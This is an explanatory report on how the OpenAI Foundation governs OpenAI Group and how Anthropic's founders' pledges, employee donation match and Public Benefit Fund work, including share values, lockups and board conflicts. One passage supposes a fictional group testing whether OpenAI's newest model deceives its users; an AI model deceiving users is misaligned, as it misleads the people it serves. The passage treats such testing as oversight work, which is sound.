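The Foundation's control over OpenAI Group comes from a special class of stock called Class N and does not depend on how much of the company it owns. As long as the Foundation keeps this stock, it alone can appoint the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell most of its assets or issue more Class N stock.

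The Foundation exercises its power over safety through the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board. By contract, the committee has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over company actions that affect safety. It can stop the release of a model even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Kolter chairs the committee, and D'Angelo, Nakasone and Christiano are members. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and must receive the same information as its directors.

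On safety and security issues, the company's charter also requires directors to consider only the mission, not what a decision would cost shareholders. On other questions, they balance the mission against financial interests, as directors of a public benefit corporation normally do.

These are strong powers for a charity to have over a company, but the people who would use them are mostly the company's directors. The Foundation's board gave the safety committee its authority, and the memorandum requires the board only to notify California before making major changes to it. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business.

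He overlooks November 2023, when the nonprofit's board fired Altman. But Altman was back within days, and of the directors who removed him, only D'Angelo is still on the board. The episode shows that the nonprofit could use its legal power, but that its decision was hard to sustain when employees and investors opposed it. The Foundation now has clearer formal rights, but its board has closer ties to the company.

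Selling ordinary shares would not weaken those rights. At the year-end 2025 valuation, raising the full $25 billion this way would reduce the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 21.4%. The Foundation would lose its power to appoint directors only if it gave up its Class N stock or agreed to weaken it. It must tell California's attorney general at least 21 days before agreeing to a charter change that would weaken the stock.

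A smaller stake might even make it easier for the Foundation to halt a release. If doing so reduced OpenAI's value by 10%, the Foundation would lose about $14 billion at its current stake, but nothing if it had already sold its shares.

### A grant that could embarrass OpenAI

Suppose that a few weeks before OpenAI lists its shares, a fictional research group called Lantern asks the Foundation for $5 million to test whether OpenAI's newest model deceives its users. Lantern plans to publish every fault it finds.

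The proposal fits the resilience program well, since Taylor wrote in March that its model safety work would support "independent testing and evaluations". Lantern would have to find someone to send it to, because the program has no public application process. Zaremba's staff would compare it with other proposals. They might know from their time at OpenAI which tests would reveal something new, but they would also be judging work that could damage a company Zaremba helped to build. When announcing Zaremba's appointment, Taylor didn't mention whether Zaremba still owns shares in OpenAI.

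If the proposal reached the board, all eleven directors would owe loyalty to the Foundation's mission and to the public, which would give them a reason to favor finding dangerous faults early. Nine of them would also have duties to OpenAI Group, which would not want bad test results in the news while it was selling shares. The company's charter would require those nine to ignore the share price in both roles if approving the grant counted as a safety decision. But that rule covers decisions by the company's board and the safety committee, and it is unclear whether it would apply to a Foundation vote on an outside grant.

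The board could protect the company without rejecting Lantern. It could ask the group to test several companies' models, show OpenAI the results before publishing them, or wait until after the listing to start. The first two requests could be reasonable, because comparisons are useful and early notice lets a company fix a flaw before attackers learn about it, but a delay would be harder to defend. Since the Foundation doesn't explain its decisions on individual proposals, neither Lantern nor the public could tell whether the directors had acted for the charity or for the company.

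The Foundation owns so much OpenAI stock that even a board with no ties to the company would have a financial reason to hesitate over the grant. If Lantern's findings reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, the Foundation would lose about $1.4 billion on paper, 280 times the cost of the grant. Directors who serve on both boards have a second conflict, which changing who votes could remove.

If all nine shared directors stepped aside, Kolter and Christiano would remain. Delaware law lets a board delegate decisions to a small committee, so the two could approve the grant themselves. Christiano would probably be sympathetic. When he was appointed, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He also wanted the world to judge developers by results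 that outsiders can verify, which is what Lantern would offer.

Christiano also advises the US government on AI, and the OpenAI Foundation says that in that job he will recuse himself from model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. That promise doesn't seem to limit what he can do as a Foundation director. He would have a different conflict if the Alignment Research Center, which he founded, applied for funding. If he stepped aside, Kolter would be the only director left. If a Carnegie Mellon laboratory applied, Kolter would have the conflict and Christiano would be the one left.

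### Selling shares with the same board

A share sale can divide the directors' loyalties too. Suppose the Foundation wants to sell $25 billion of stock soon after a listing to spread its risk. The timing could be bad for OpenAI Group, because investors may take a large sale by the controlling shareholder as a sign that insiders expect the price to fall.

If the news lowered the price by 5%, OpenAI would lose about $27 billion of its year-end 2025 valuation. Most of that loss would fall on other shareholders. A director thinking only of the Foundation might accept its share of the loss in return for safer assets. A director who also had to help OpenAI Group raise money might ask the Foundation to sell less or wait, which might delay its grants.

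After a listing, sharing directors with OpenAI would make it harder for the Foundation to sell its shares. These directors learn about revenue, new models and safety incidents before the public does, and insider-trading law would restrict the Foundation's sales while it had important information that other investors lacked. The Foundation could arrange sales months in advance or sell only in the periods after OpenAI published its results. A separate investment board that received no confidential company information could sell more freely.

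### A separate board for grants?

The strongest demands for separation have come from nonprofit coalitions. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, a leader of Eyes on OpenAI, asked in the Chronicle whether the Foundation was "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation pointed to California's nonprofit health insurers, which became for-profit companies in the 1990s only after preserving their charitable assets for the public. The money went to new institutions, including the California Endowment, whose boards were separate from the insurers.

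Former OpenAI employees have focused more on control and safety than on grants. Not For Private Gain, whose members include a former employee, warned in November 2025 that the safety committee relied on a handful of part-time directors, according to *OpenAI Report Card*. The same concern applies to grantmaking, because directors who spend five hours a week on the nonprofit can't read many proposals closely, especially if they also have to oversee the release of new AI models.

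The health insurers are an imperfect precedent, because their new foundations gave away money but did not have to control the companies. Critics also cite the Novo Nordisk Foundation in Denmark, which does both. Its board is not fully independent of the drug company it controls, though critics describe it that way, because the foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, also became chair of Novo Nordisk in November 2025. One shared chair is still far less overlap than at OpenAI, where nine of eleven directors sit on both boards.

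OpenAI defends its shared directors as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". If different boards oversaw the Foundation and the company, they might disagree about a model release when a quick decision mattered. Directors who attend company meetings also know which risks its researchers are worried about, and can fund work on them before outsiders know about them. The Foundation also has more influence over OpenAI than any other funder. If Lantern discovered a dangerous fault, most funders could only publicize it, while the Foundation's safety committee could stop the company from releasing the model.

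Taylor's argument that the Foundation has more to give away when OpenAI succeeds is a reason for the Foundation to own OpenAI stock. It is often treated as a reason for the two to share directors too, but it doesn't support that, because the stock would be worth the same to a separate board.

The argument from technical knowledge is better, but Kolter's position weakens it. He receives the same information as the company's directors without a vote on its board, and Christiano is also an observer. If observer access is enough for overseeing the most dangerous models, it should be enough for choosing grants. The Foundation also doesn't need shared directors to influence the company, because its influence comes from the Class N stock and the safety committee's contract.

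For the same reason, OpenAI could separate grantmaking from control fairly easily. The Foundation could keep the Class N stock and the safety committee, and transfer some ordinary shares to a new charity with its own board. The new charity would choose grants and decide when to sell its shares. It might count as a private foundation, and many critics would welcome the resulting yearly payout requirement and limit on how much OpenAI stock it could keep. The Foundation would need to give the new charity the same rights it has to use OpenAI's staff and technology for free. Otherwise, the charity's grantmakers would lose the technical help that supporters of a single board value.

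A smaller reform would leave most grants with the present board and give those that affect OpenAI to directors who serve only the Foundation. Grants for Alzheimer's research or youth orchestras rarely threaten the company, so a new institution to handle them would add little protection. Grants for model testing or research critical of AI products are more likely to threaten it. Two such directors are too few to decide these grants while also overseeing model safety, particularly when either may have ties to an applicant. The Foundation would need to appoint several more directors who stay off the company's board, and pay all of them itself.

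## What have Anthropic's founders and employees pledged, and when can their shares move?

Anthropic's seven founders own their shares personally, and each founder, not a board, will decide when to give and to whom. More than two thousand employees can do the same with smaller amounts, and Anthropic adds its own shares to what they give.

Dario Amodei set out the founders' pledge in an essay of 26 January 2026. He wrote that wealthy people "have an obligation to help solve this problem", meaning extreme concentration of wealth, and criticized tech billionaires who dismiss philanthropy as fraudulent or useless. Forbes estimated each founder's fortune at $3.7 billion at the time, according to Fore (2026) in *Anthropic's billionaire cofounders are giving away 80% of their wealth*. That estimate put the pledge at about $21 billion.

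In October Anthropic repeated the pledge in its S-1, the registration document for its listing, but warned investors that the pledges are "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, Canelakes reports. The founders have not settled the timing, amounts or recipients. Companies word these documents cautiously because investors can sue over misleading statements, so the warning is weak evidence of the founders' intentions. Still, each founder is free to give less than 80%, and no charity is in an obvious position to object because none has been named as a recipient.

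### What the founders' 80% is worth

The pledge covers about 1.35 billion shares (80% of 1.69 billion), so every $1 change in the share price changes its value by about $1.35 billion. It was worth about $112 billion at the $83 offer price, which Anthropic (2026) confirmed when the listing closed.

The price has swung widely since then. In the week of 23 November it fell as low as $73.85, and it closed at $106.45 on 30 November, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). On 4 December it reached a record $124.17, then fell to $114.44 by 9:47 a.m. in New York, according to a brief in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻, *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

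| Date | Share price | Value of the founders' 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Private funding round, May to June 2026 | $58.90 | $80 billion |
| Offer price, 18 November | $83.00 | $112 billion |
| First public trade, 19 November | $111.50 | $151 billion |
| Low in the week of 23 November | $73.85 | $100 billion |
| Close, 30 November | $106.45 | $144 billion |
| 9:47 a.m., 4 December | $114.44 | $155 billion |

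These values are slightly too high because the share counts include about 15 million stock options that the founders would have to pay to exercise.

The seven founders are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah. Each had between 232 million and 244 million shares before the listing, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*. If they all kept exactly 20%, each would have about $5.5 billion at the 4 December price. The pledge described in the S-1 does not include Benjamin Mann, who has been at Anthropic since it began and often appears in the press as a co-founder, because the filing does not count him as one.

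Lichtenberg found that Dario Amodei has already given 4.6 million shares, about 2% of his original stake, to donor-advised funds. The shares are worth about $526 million at $114.44 a share. Amodei no longer owns them, but the money may not have reached any working charity, and he has not explained whether the gift counts toward his 80% pledge.

Each founder also sold 3,378,378 shares in the listing for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). The wording of the pledge therefore matters more than it did in January, when nearly everything the founders owned was Anthropic stock. If they pledged 80% of their wealth, as Fore put it, about $224 million of each founder's pre-tax proceeds should go to charity, or nearly $1.6 billion in all. If they pledged 80% of their equity, a founder could argue that the pledge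 excludes this cash and covers only the roughly 237 million shares each still holds. No lockup applies to the cash, so the founders could give it away now.

### How the employee match works

About half of Anthropic's 5,300 employees take part in its equity donation program. The plan documents filed with the S-1 set two matching rates. Employees who joined by 2024 get a three-to-one match in company shares on donations of up to half of their stock. Later hires get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter of theirs, and founders get no match.

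The table shows what happens to 100,000 shares if an employee gives as much as the company will match, and if a founder gives 80%.

| Donor | Gives | Company adds | Charity receives | Value at $114.44 | Donor keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined by 2024 | 50,000 | 150,000 | 200,000 | $22.9 million | 50,000 |
| Joined later | 25,000 | 25,000 | 50,000 | $5.7 million | 75,000 |
| Founder | 80,000 | None | 80,000 | $9.2 million | 20,000 |

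The early employee keeps more than the founder, yet the charity receives two and a half times as much through the employee's pledge as through the founder's. Employees can give more than the cap, but the company doesn't match the extra shares.

Taxes make the early employees' terms even better. Suppose one of them lives in California and paid almost nothing for her shares. If she sold one at $114.44, federal and state taxes could take about 37%, leaving her with $72. If she donates the share instead, she gives up that $72, but charities get four shares worth $458, and she may also get a deduction. This probably helps explain why so many employees take part.

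To give the founders a three-for-one match on 1.35 billion shares, Anthropic would have had to issue more than 4 billion new ones, equal to about 30% of all its shares outstanding after the listing.

Even without the founders, the match costs other shareholders a good deal. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026), a summary of *TechCrunch*'s analysis, reports that Anthropic reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. At $114.44 each, those shares are worth about $63 billion. If the company issued all of them on top of the 13.4 billion outstanding, an investor with 1% of Anthropic would then own about 0.96%. Pledges made since September would add to the cost.

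The matching shares are Class N stock, which has no vote on most matters, so issuing them does not immediately dilute anyone's voting power. But Class N shares generally convert into voting shares when their owner sells them to an outsider, so the dilution would come when the charities sell.

Investors who bought in the listing could read about the match beforehand and decide what to pay. Earlier investors have a stronger complaint, because the match dilutes their stake and they can't choose the charities. Anthropic could answer that the match is a form of pay. If it attracts researchers who would otherwise want higher salaries, shareholders benefit too, though nobody outside the company can tell how much.

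*TechCrunch* estimated that employees had pledged about $23 billion of their own shares and that the company would add $53 billion, both at roughly $95 a share. At the 4 December price, the total is about $92 billion. The company's figure is based on a number in the S-1, but the employees' figure is much less certain. The 550 million matching shares would correspond to 183 million pledged shares, worth $17 billion at $95, if every pledge were matched three for one, and to 550 million, worth $52 billion, if every pledge were matched one for one. The $23 billion estimate would be right if about two-thirds of the pledged shares came from people who joined by 2024, which is plausible because early employees usually own more stock and can have more of it matched.

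### When a gift becomes final

A gift of shares becomes irrevocable when the donor transfers them to a charity or to the sponsor of a donor-advised fund. Until then, the founders can change their minds. It is less clear whether an employee can withdraw a pledge made under the matching program. Anthropic considers the pledges firm enough to reserve stock for them, but the reserve binds only the company's shares.

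Employees can deduct a gift to a donor-advised fund in the year they make it, so they have a strong reason to give in the year they sell a lot of stock and owe the most tax. They can generally deduct gifts of long-held shares to these funds up to 30% of their income that year, and deduct any remainder over the next five years. Large transfers are therefore likely in 2027, when most of the stock becomes free to sell, but grants from the funds to working charities could follow over many years.

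Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, expects AI employees to give faster than earlier generations of donors because they can already see what AI is doing. "And they are giving now, right?" he told the Associated Press. Nash has a commercial interest, since Daffy provides some of the accounts. The AP also quoted nonprofits that aren't counting on an immediate windfall.

### The lockup calendar

Anthropic's lockup ends in stages. The table combines the outer limits that Canelakes reported with the release dates in MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) and the percentages in Novaknown. The 180-day and 365-day periods start on 18 November 2026, the date of the prospectus.

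| Date | Who | What they can sell or transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Employees, consultants, and directors and officers other than founders | 10% of their locked-up shares, up to 315 million in all |
| 15 December 2026 to 2 February 2027 | Larger holders, starting with 1.8% of their shares | About 1.3 billion shares in four steps |
| Second full trading day after the 2026 annual results | Employees and other holders | Another 35% for employees; about 1.7 billion shares in all |
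| 17 May 2027 at the latest; possibly sooner after first-quarter results | Most holders | The rest |
| Around 17 May 2027 | Founders | 29% of their shares |
| 18 November 2027 at the latest; possibly sooner after third-quarter results | Founders | The rest |

The early-release conditions may free shares only a few weeks before the two outer limits, because companies usually publish first-quarter results in late April or May and third-quarter results in late October or November.

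An early employee with 100,000 locked-up shares could sell or give away 10,000 from the first day of trading, and can do the same with another 35,000 after the annual results, probably in February or March. The total of 45,000 is still below the 50,000 that Anthropic would match. A later hire with the same number of shares could by then give all 25,000 that Anthropic would match. This is consistent with the Associated Press report that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their stock until spring.

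If the lockup treats gifts like sales, the founders will have to wait longer, until the autumn, to fulfill their whole pledge. In May, they will be able to give away 29% of their remaining shares, or about 480 million, worth $55 billion at $114.44 each. Giving away all of those would fulfill only about 36% of the pledge. Nothing obliges the founders to give the other 870 million or so in the autumn.

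Charities will be selling at the same time as everyone else. Donor-advised fund sponsors usually sell donated stock quickly, and *TechCrunch*'s estimates imply that employee gifts and matches could bring them about 800 million shares, nearly as many as were traded on the first day. Michael Kramer, an investor, warns in the MarketWatch article that new supply may push the price down over the next year. But Anthropic published the schedule before the listing, so buyers could already have allowed for it in the price. The shares had a strong week at the end of November, two weeks before the first dated release, which suggests that at least some buyers were not worried.

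Outsiders will be able to follow some of the founders' gifts. Dario and Daniela Amodei, as officers and directors, must report gifts of Anthropic shares to the Securities and Exchange Commission within two business days. Those reports will show shares given to a foundation or a donor-advised fund, but not the grants it makes. Ordinary employees do not file them.

### How the founders keep their votes

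The founders can give away 80% of their shares and still control most shareholder votes through the Founder LLC. The LLC holds a single Class F share, which has no economic value and carries 50.1% of the general vote however many ordinary shares exist.

The founders also hold Class A shares, the ordinary kind with one vote each. Just after the listing, they held about 1.66 billion of Anthropic's 7.73 billion Class A shares, or 21%. These gave them roughly another 11% of all votes, for a total of about 61%. Giving away the full 80% would cut their economic stake by four-fifths but leave them with about 52% of the votes.

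According to Sataua, a founder must keep 2% of their Class A shares to stay in the LLC. For most founders, that is a little under 5 million shares, worth about $540 million at $114.44 a share.

One founder, Dario Amodei, still votes the 4.6 million shares he gave to donor-advised funds, through proxies, which are agreements that let one person vote another's stock. The proxies are irrevocable, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). If all seven founders made the same arrangement for everything they have pledged, their voting power would stay at about 61% until the charities sold the shares.

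The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects a majority of the company's directors through its own class of stock. But the founders can overrule the Trust if the employees support them, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company largely as they like until enough of them leave.

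This arrangement makes the pledge easier to keep, because Anthropic's founders have little reason to hold on to stock to retain control, as founders of other companies sometimes do. It also makes the pledge a smaller sacrifice than it looks from the dollar figures. Amodei presented the pledge as a response to concentrated wealth. Giving away the shares would partly address that, but seven people would still hold a majority of the votes at a company worth well over $1 trillion.

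### Which causes may benefit

The founders have committed only to supporting "philanthropic causes". According to the Associated Press, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that at least one founder would donate within weeks to Trump Accounts, a federal savings program for children.

Employees choose their own recipients, and observers expect many to favor groups connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. Faisal lists GiveWell, which funds global health programs, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, as likely recipients along with AI safety research. To prepare, GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has raised money to supply many more of them with the mobile phones they need to receive payments. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, expects "quite a bit"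 of new money for animal causes but thinks his field has learned not to depend on a single funder.

Neither the founders nor Anthropic has announced how much they will give to AI safety. The founders' careers suggest that they care about it, but they may not donate to it. When Anthropic explained why it was setting up its own charitable fund, it wrote that most work on its mission, including safety research, happens inside the company. A founder who agrees may feel that Anthropic already pays for AI safety work through its salaries, and give to anti-poverty or medical causes instead. An employee who thinks the field needs critics outside the companies would have reason to fund them, and could use a three-for-one match to do so.

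### OpenAI's staff and leaders

Olson (2026) argues in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that both companies' listings will create some of the world's largest charitable organizations. A charity received 26% of OpenAI in the recapitalization, before any individual decided to donate. At Anthropic, the founders' pledge, the employees' pledges with their match, and the company's own fund add up to about 3 billion shares, or 18% of the total if every option and convertible note becomes stock, but individuals or the company still have to hand over nearly all of these shares.

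Sam Altman has no OpenAI equity to pledge. In 2024 he signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away more than half of their fortunes, but his fortune comes from other investments. OpenAI employees and leaders who do own stock may have made their own charitable plans. If the company has a matching program similar in scale to Anthropic's, it should appear in the registration document that OpenAI must publish before its shares can trade.

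## What is Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, and who controls it?

Anthropic has set aside stock of its own, in addition to whatever its founders and employees give. It announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026 and had moved 846,840,960 shares into the Fund by the time it filed for its listing eight days later. Those shares were 5% of the company's fully diluted shares at 30 June, a count that treats every option and convertible security as if it had already become stock. At the 4 December price of $114.44, the Fund's shares were worth about $97 billion.

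The Fund's stake is already below 5% because Anthropic issued new shares in the listing. Canelakes reports a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion at the $83 offer price, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, of which the Fund holds about 4.7%.

Anthropic has described the Fund's purpose only through examples, which do not include AI safety research. The most specific example is help for workers who lose out to AI. The company has already committed $200 million to this but thinks "bolder approaches may be needed." The Fund is large enough to pay for them. Giving $20,000 to each of a million displaced workers would cost $20 billion, about a fifth of what the Fund holds.

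Anthropic promised in its announcement that the Fund's Anthropic equity would not be used for lobbying or political giving in the United States or abroad. According to Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), the company's S-1 does not repeat this promise. Anthropic can still spend other money on politics. Canelakes reports that it gave $40 million in 2026 to Public First Action, a bipartisan group that campaigns for AI safeguards.

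As of 23 November, Anthropic had not announced when the Fund would start paying out or how much it would pay each year. Anthropic's $50 million commitment to Bay Area nonprofits came from elsewhere in the company, not from the Fund.

### How the Fund can grow

Anthropic's board may add shares to the Fund as the stock rises. In the announcement, Anthropic described this as another 2% for every 50% increase in the company's value "above a set baseline". That could mean equal steps of $41.50, half of the $83 offer price, in which case the Fund could grow when the stock reaches $124.50, $166 and $207.50.

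The S-1 has a stricter rule, under which each milestone is "50% above the prior share price milestone", starting from the $83 offer price, so the steps compound. The second milestone is $186.75 (83 × 1.5 × 1.5), and a fifth would be about $630, compared with $290.50 if each step added 50% of the offer price.

The table shows the most the Fund could receive in two steps. It assumes that Anthropic starts with 18 billion fully diluted shares and issues no others, and that the Fund gives nothing away.

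| | Share price | Shares added | Fund's total shares | Fund's stake | Value at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $83.00 | | 847 million | 4.7% | $70 billion |
| First step | $124.50 | 360 million | 1.21 billion | 6.6% | $150 billion |
| Second step | $186.75 | 367 million | 1.57 billion | 8.4% | $294 billion |

Token Runner's chart shows the stake rising to 7% and then 9%. The figures here are lower because they account for the shares sold in the listing and for the increase in total shares with each new block.

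Before the board can add shares, the stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the previous 120 trading days, and its average over the ten days before the new shares are issued must also be above it. On 4 December the stock reached $124.17, 33 cents short of the first milestone of $124.50. Even if it closed above that every day from then on, the board could not add shares until about mid-April 2027.

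Even then, the directors could add 0.5% or nothing, because the S-1 allows "up to" 2% at the board's discretion. Anthropic compares the design with the escalating stock awards that technology companies often give executives, and says it is directing that equity to the public benefit instead. But an executive who meets an award's targets usually has a contractual right to the shares, and the Fund doesn't. OpenAI's warrant is much harder to trigger, but it is a contract with the OpenAI Foundation, so OpenAI's directors can't simply decide not to honor it.

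### What Anthropic keeps by owning the Fund

Anthropic is the Fund's only owner. At OpenAI, a charity controls the company, whereas at Anthropic the company controls the charitable money.

An LLC's owner normally chooses its managers. Anthropic hasn't named any. Until its board approves a governance structure, the board "will determine the allocations and distributions", according to the S-1. The seven directors who oversee the business therefore also decide whether the Fund sells shares, who gets the money and when.

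The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026). Shareholders elect the other three, and the founders' LLC holds a majority of that vote. Two of the founders, Dario and Daniela Amodei, are directors. The Trust's members choose their successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

The Trust gives outsiders some indirect influence over the Fund. Its members could choose directors who care about giving the money away well, but they don't approve grants, and they are also choosing those directors to run a very large company. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body." If he is right, directors may manage the Fund competently without prioritizing AI safety.

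Anthropic can probably take the shares back, because the owner of an LLC generally can unless the LLC's internal rules say otherwise. Anthropic has not published those rules. In October, it promised to explain the Fund's structure and governance "in the coming months".

It is also unclear whether shareholders have any say. Anthropic said in its announcement that the 5% was "subject to stockholder approval", but the S-1 reports the transfer without mentioning a vote. Shareholders in a private company can usually approve something in writing without a meeting, so they may have approved the transfer without drawing attention.

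The Fund holds Class N stock, the same non-voting stock Anthropic uses for its employee match. Even if the shares carried votes, Delaware law would generally stop a company from voting its own stock through a subsidiary. If a single charity received all 847 million shares and they converted into voting stock, the charity would have about 5% of the general vote, and the founders' LLC would still have 50.1%.

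The shares are legally outstanding, but for accounting purposes they do not count as outstanding while the Fund holds them. This reflects the economics, since a company gains nothing by owning its own stock and Anthropic's other shareholders lose nothing until the shares leave the Fund. Setting up the Fund has therefore cost investors almost nothing so far. If the Fund gave away all its shares, an investor who owned 1% of the rest of the company would own about 0.95% of the whole company.

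A large gift could also make Anthropic's results look bad. The company already records an expense for its employee donation match, which came to $541 million in 2025. If it treated gifts from the Fund the same way, giving away all the shares at $114.44 each would add a $97 billion expense, nearly six times its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026. No cash would leave the company, but directors worried about how investors read quarterly results might prefer to give slowly.

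Anthropic owns the Fund, so Anthropic's creditors could probably claim the Fund's assets if the company became insolvent. This hardly matters while the Fund holds only Anthropic stock, which would be close to worthless by then. It would matter much more if the Fund sold shares and kept the cash. Zinner puts Anthropic's contractual commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. If the Fund had $40 billion in cash when the company failed to meet those commitments, suppliers and lenders could claim money that the public had been told to expect. They would have a much harder time claiming money that Anthropic had given to a separate charity years earlier.

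### An LLC compared with a charity

Anthropic chose an LLC over a charity organized under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, which covers both public charities and private foundations. A charity funded entirely by Anthropic would probably have been a private foundation.

| | Public Benefit Fund | 501(c)(3) charity |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Anthropic's board, until it approves another structure | The charity's own board, which Anthropic could appoint but which must serve the charity's purposes |
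| Tax | No deduction until the Fund gives to an actual charity; Anthropic owes tax on any investment income | Deduction when Anthropic gives the shares, within yearly limits; little or no tax on investment income |
| Disclosure | No public tax return of its own; investors learn what securities rules require | A public annual return listing assets, grants and senior staff's pay |
| Permanence | Anthropic can change the purpose or take assets back, unless it has agreed not to | Assets must stay in charitable use, even if the charity closes |

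Tax probably had less to do with the choice than it would for an individual donor. A corporation can generally deduct charitable gifts only up to 10% of its taxable income each year. If Anthropic had $5 billion of taxable income a year, it could deduct at most $500 million a year, so it could deduct only a small fraction of a $97 billion gift, even after carrying the unused deduction forward for five years.

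Anthropic says it wanted flexibility, which is a better reason. A charity can help people who are poor or in distress, but it would have trouble justifying payments to every translator or paralegal whose job AI had changed, including those who were doing well. An LLC can make those payments, and it can invest in a business that retrains workers without having to show that the investment serves a charitable purpose.

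Anthropic might also have struggled to keep this much stock in a foundation. The limit on how much of one business a private foundation may own also counts the holdings of the foundation's insiders. Since the founders' LLC has a majority of the votes, a foundation funded by Anthropic would probably have had to reduce its stake to about 2% within five years. An LLC can hold 5% indefinitely and benefit if the price rises. Holding the stock indefinitely is a disadvantage for people who need the money soon, because the limit would have forced a foundation to sell or give away most of its shares.

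The LLC is weak on disclosure and permanence, but Anthropic could fix much of this without giving up flexibility. It could publish a yearly list of payments, appoint managers from outside the company, bar the Fund from returning assets to its owner and set a minimum yearly payout. The governance plan that Anthropic has promised will show whether it is willing to accept any of these limits. Without them, the 5% is roughly a plan by the board to issue shares for good causes at some point.

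### Is a fifth of Anthropic dedicated to the public good?

When Anthropic announced the Fund, it also said that "roughly 20%" of its shares would be dedicated to the public good. ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026) explains that this figure combines the Fund with the founders' pledges and the employee donation program. Anthropic didn't publish a breakdown.

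The table below reconstructs one by dividing each part by the fully diluted total at 30 June, about 16.9 billion shares. The employee figures are based on *TechCrunch*'s estimates, and the figure for employees' own pledges is the least certain.

| Part | Shares | Percentage of Anthropic | Who can still change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Anthropic's board |
| Founders' pledges | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | Each founder |
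| Company match for employees | 550 million | 3.2% | Depends on employees' gifts and the program's terms |
| Employees' own pledges | About 242 million | 1.4% | Unclear until the employee transfers the shares |
| Total | 2.99 billion | 17.6% | |

"Roughly 20%" is consistent with the arithmetic. The same pledges would be about 22% of the 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the listing.

The word "dedicated" is harder to defend, because the Fund and the founders' pledges make up nearly three-quarters of the total and neither is final yet, apart from the shares Dario Amodei has already put into donor-advised funds. The employee program is more firmly established, because it was operating before the Fund existed and the company recorded a $541 million expense for it in 2025.

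The claim also combines Anthropic's contributions with those of individuals. Anthropic is providing less than half of the total, through the Fund and the match, in stock at its shareholders' expense. The rest belongs to individuals, who could have given it away without Anthropic's help. Only the Fund's 5% was new in October, since Anthropic dates the founders' pledge to the company's founding.

### OpenAI's proposal for a public wealth fund

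OpenAI has discussed giving away a similar percentage, but to the US government. *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (The Irish Times, July 2026) reported early talks on a public ownership deal as political pressure on the company grew. Altman has argued that giving the public a financial stake is the best way to share the gains from AI.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* describes a plan for OpenAI to donate between 1% and 5% of its equity to a Public Wealth Fund, which would share the returns with citizens at no cost to taxpayers. OpenAI had discussed the idea with White House officials for more than a year. Neither outlet reported an agreement or a transfer of shares, so the plan had not become a firm pledge.

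At OpenAI's year-end 2025 valuation of about $539 billion, the stake would have been worth between $5 billion and $27 billion. If OpenAI had issued new shares to give the government 5%, the charitable OpenAI Foundation's stake would have fallen from 26% to 24.7%, a loss of about $7 billion at that valuation.

If the government received the shares, OpenAI could no longer take them back or decide who benefited, as Anthropic still can with its Fund. The gift would be more permanent, but a later Congress could still redirect the money to other spending. A payment to every citizen would also be small, since $27 billion divided among about 340 million Americans is roughly $80 each. Anthropic's board could concentrate its money on the workers who had lost the most, if it decided to pay them at all.

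## Can a founder be made to keep a charitable pledge?

If an Anthropic founder decided to keep pledged shares, a charity that wanted them would have to convince a court that the pledge was a contract, or close enough to one to be enforced. State law governs that question, and states differ on how much a charity must prove.

### Why a promised gift usually binds nobody

US courts enforce promises made as part of a bargain, but not promises in general. If Ana promises Ben $1,000 for his bicycle and Ben promises to hand it over, either can sue if the other backs out. But if she promises him the money just because she likes him, he has no claim when she changes her mind.

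The second promise lacks consideration, which is something given in exchange. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of the law that courts may follow or ignore, defines consideration as an act or return promise that the person making the promise seeks in exchange for it and receives (reproduced in H2O's *Grounds for Enforcing Promises*). Saying what a gift is for doesn't turn it into an exchange. An old treatise excerpted in Chest of Books' *Charitable Subscriptions* explains that promising a tramp $20 to buy an overcoat is no more binding than promising him $20 to spend as he likes.

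Drennan's *Charitable Pledges* (2015) lists the usual reasons for this rule. People promise gifts in emotional moments or to impress others, and a dishonest plaintiff could easily invent an informal promise. Someone who never receives a promised gift is usually no worse off.

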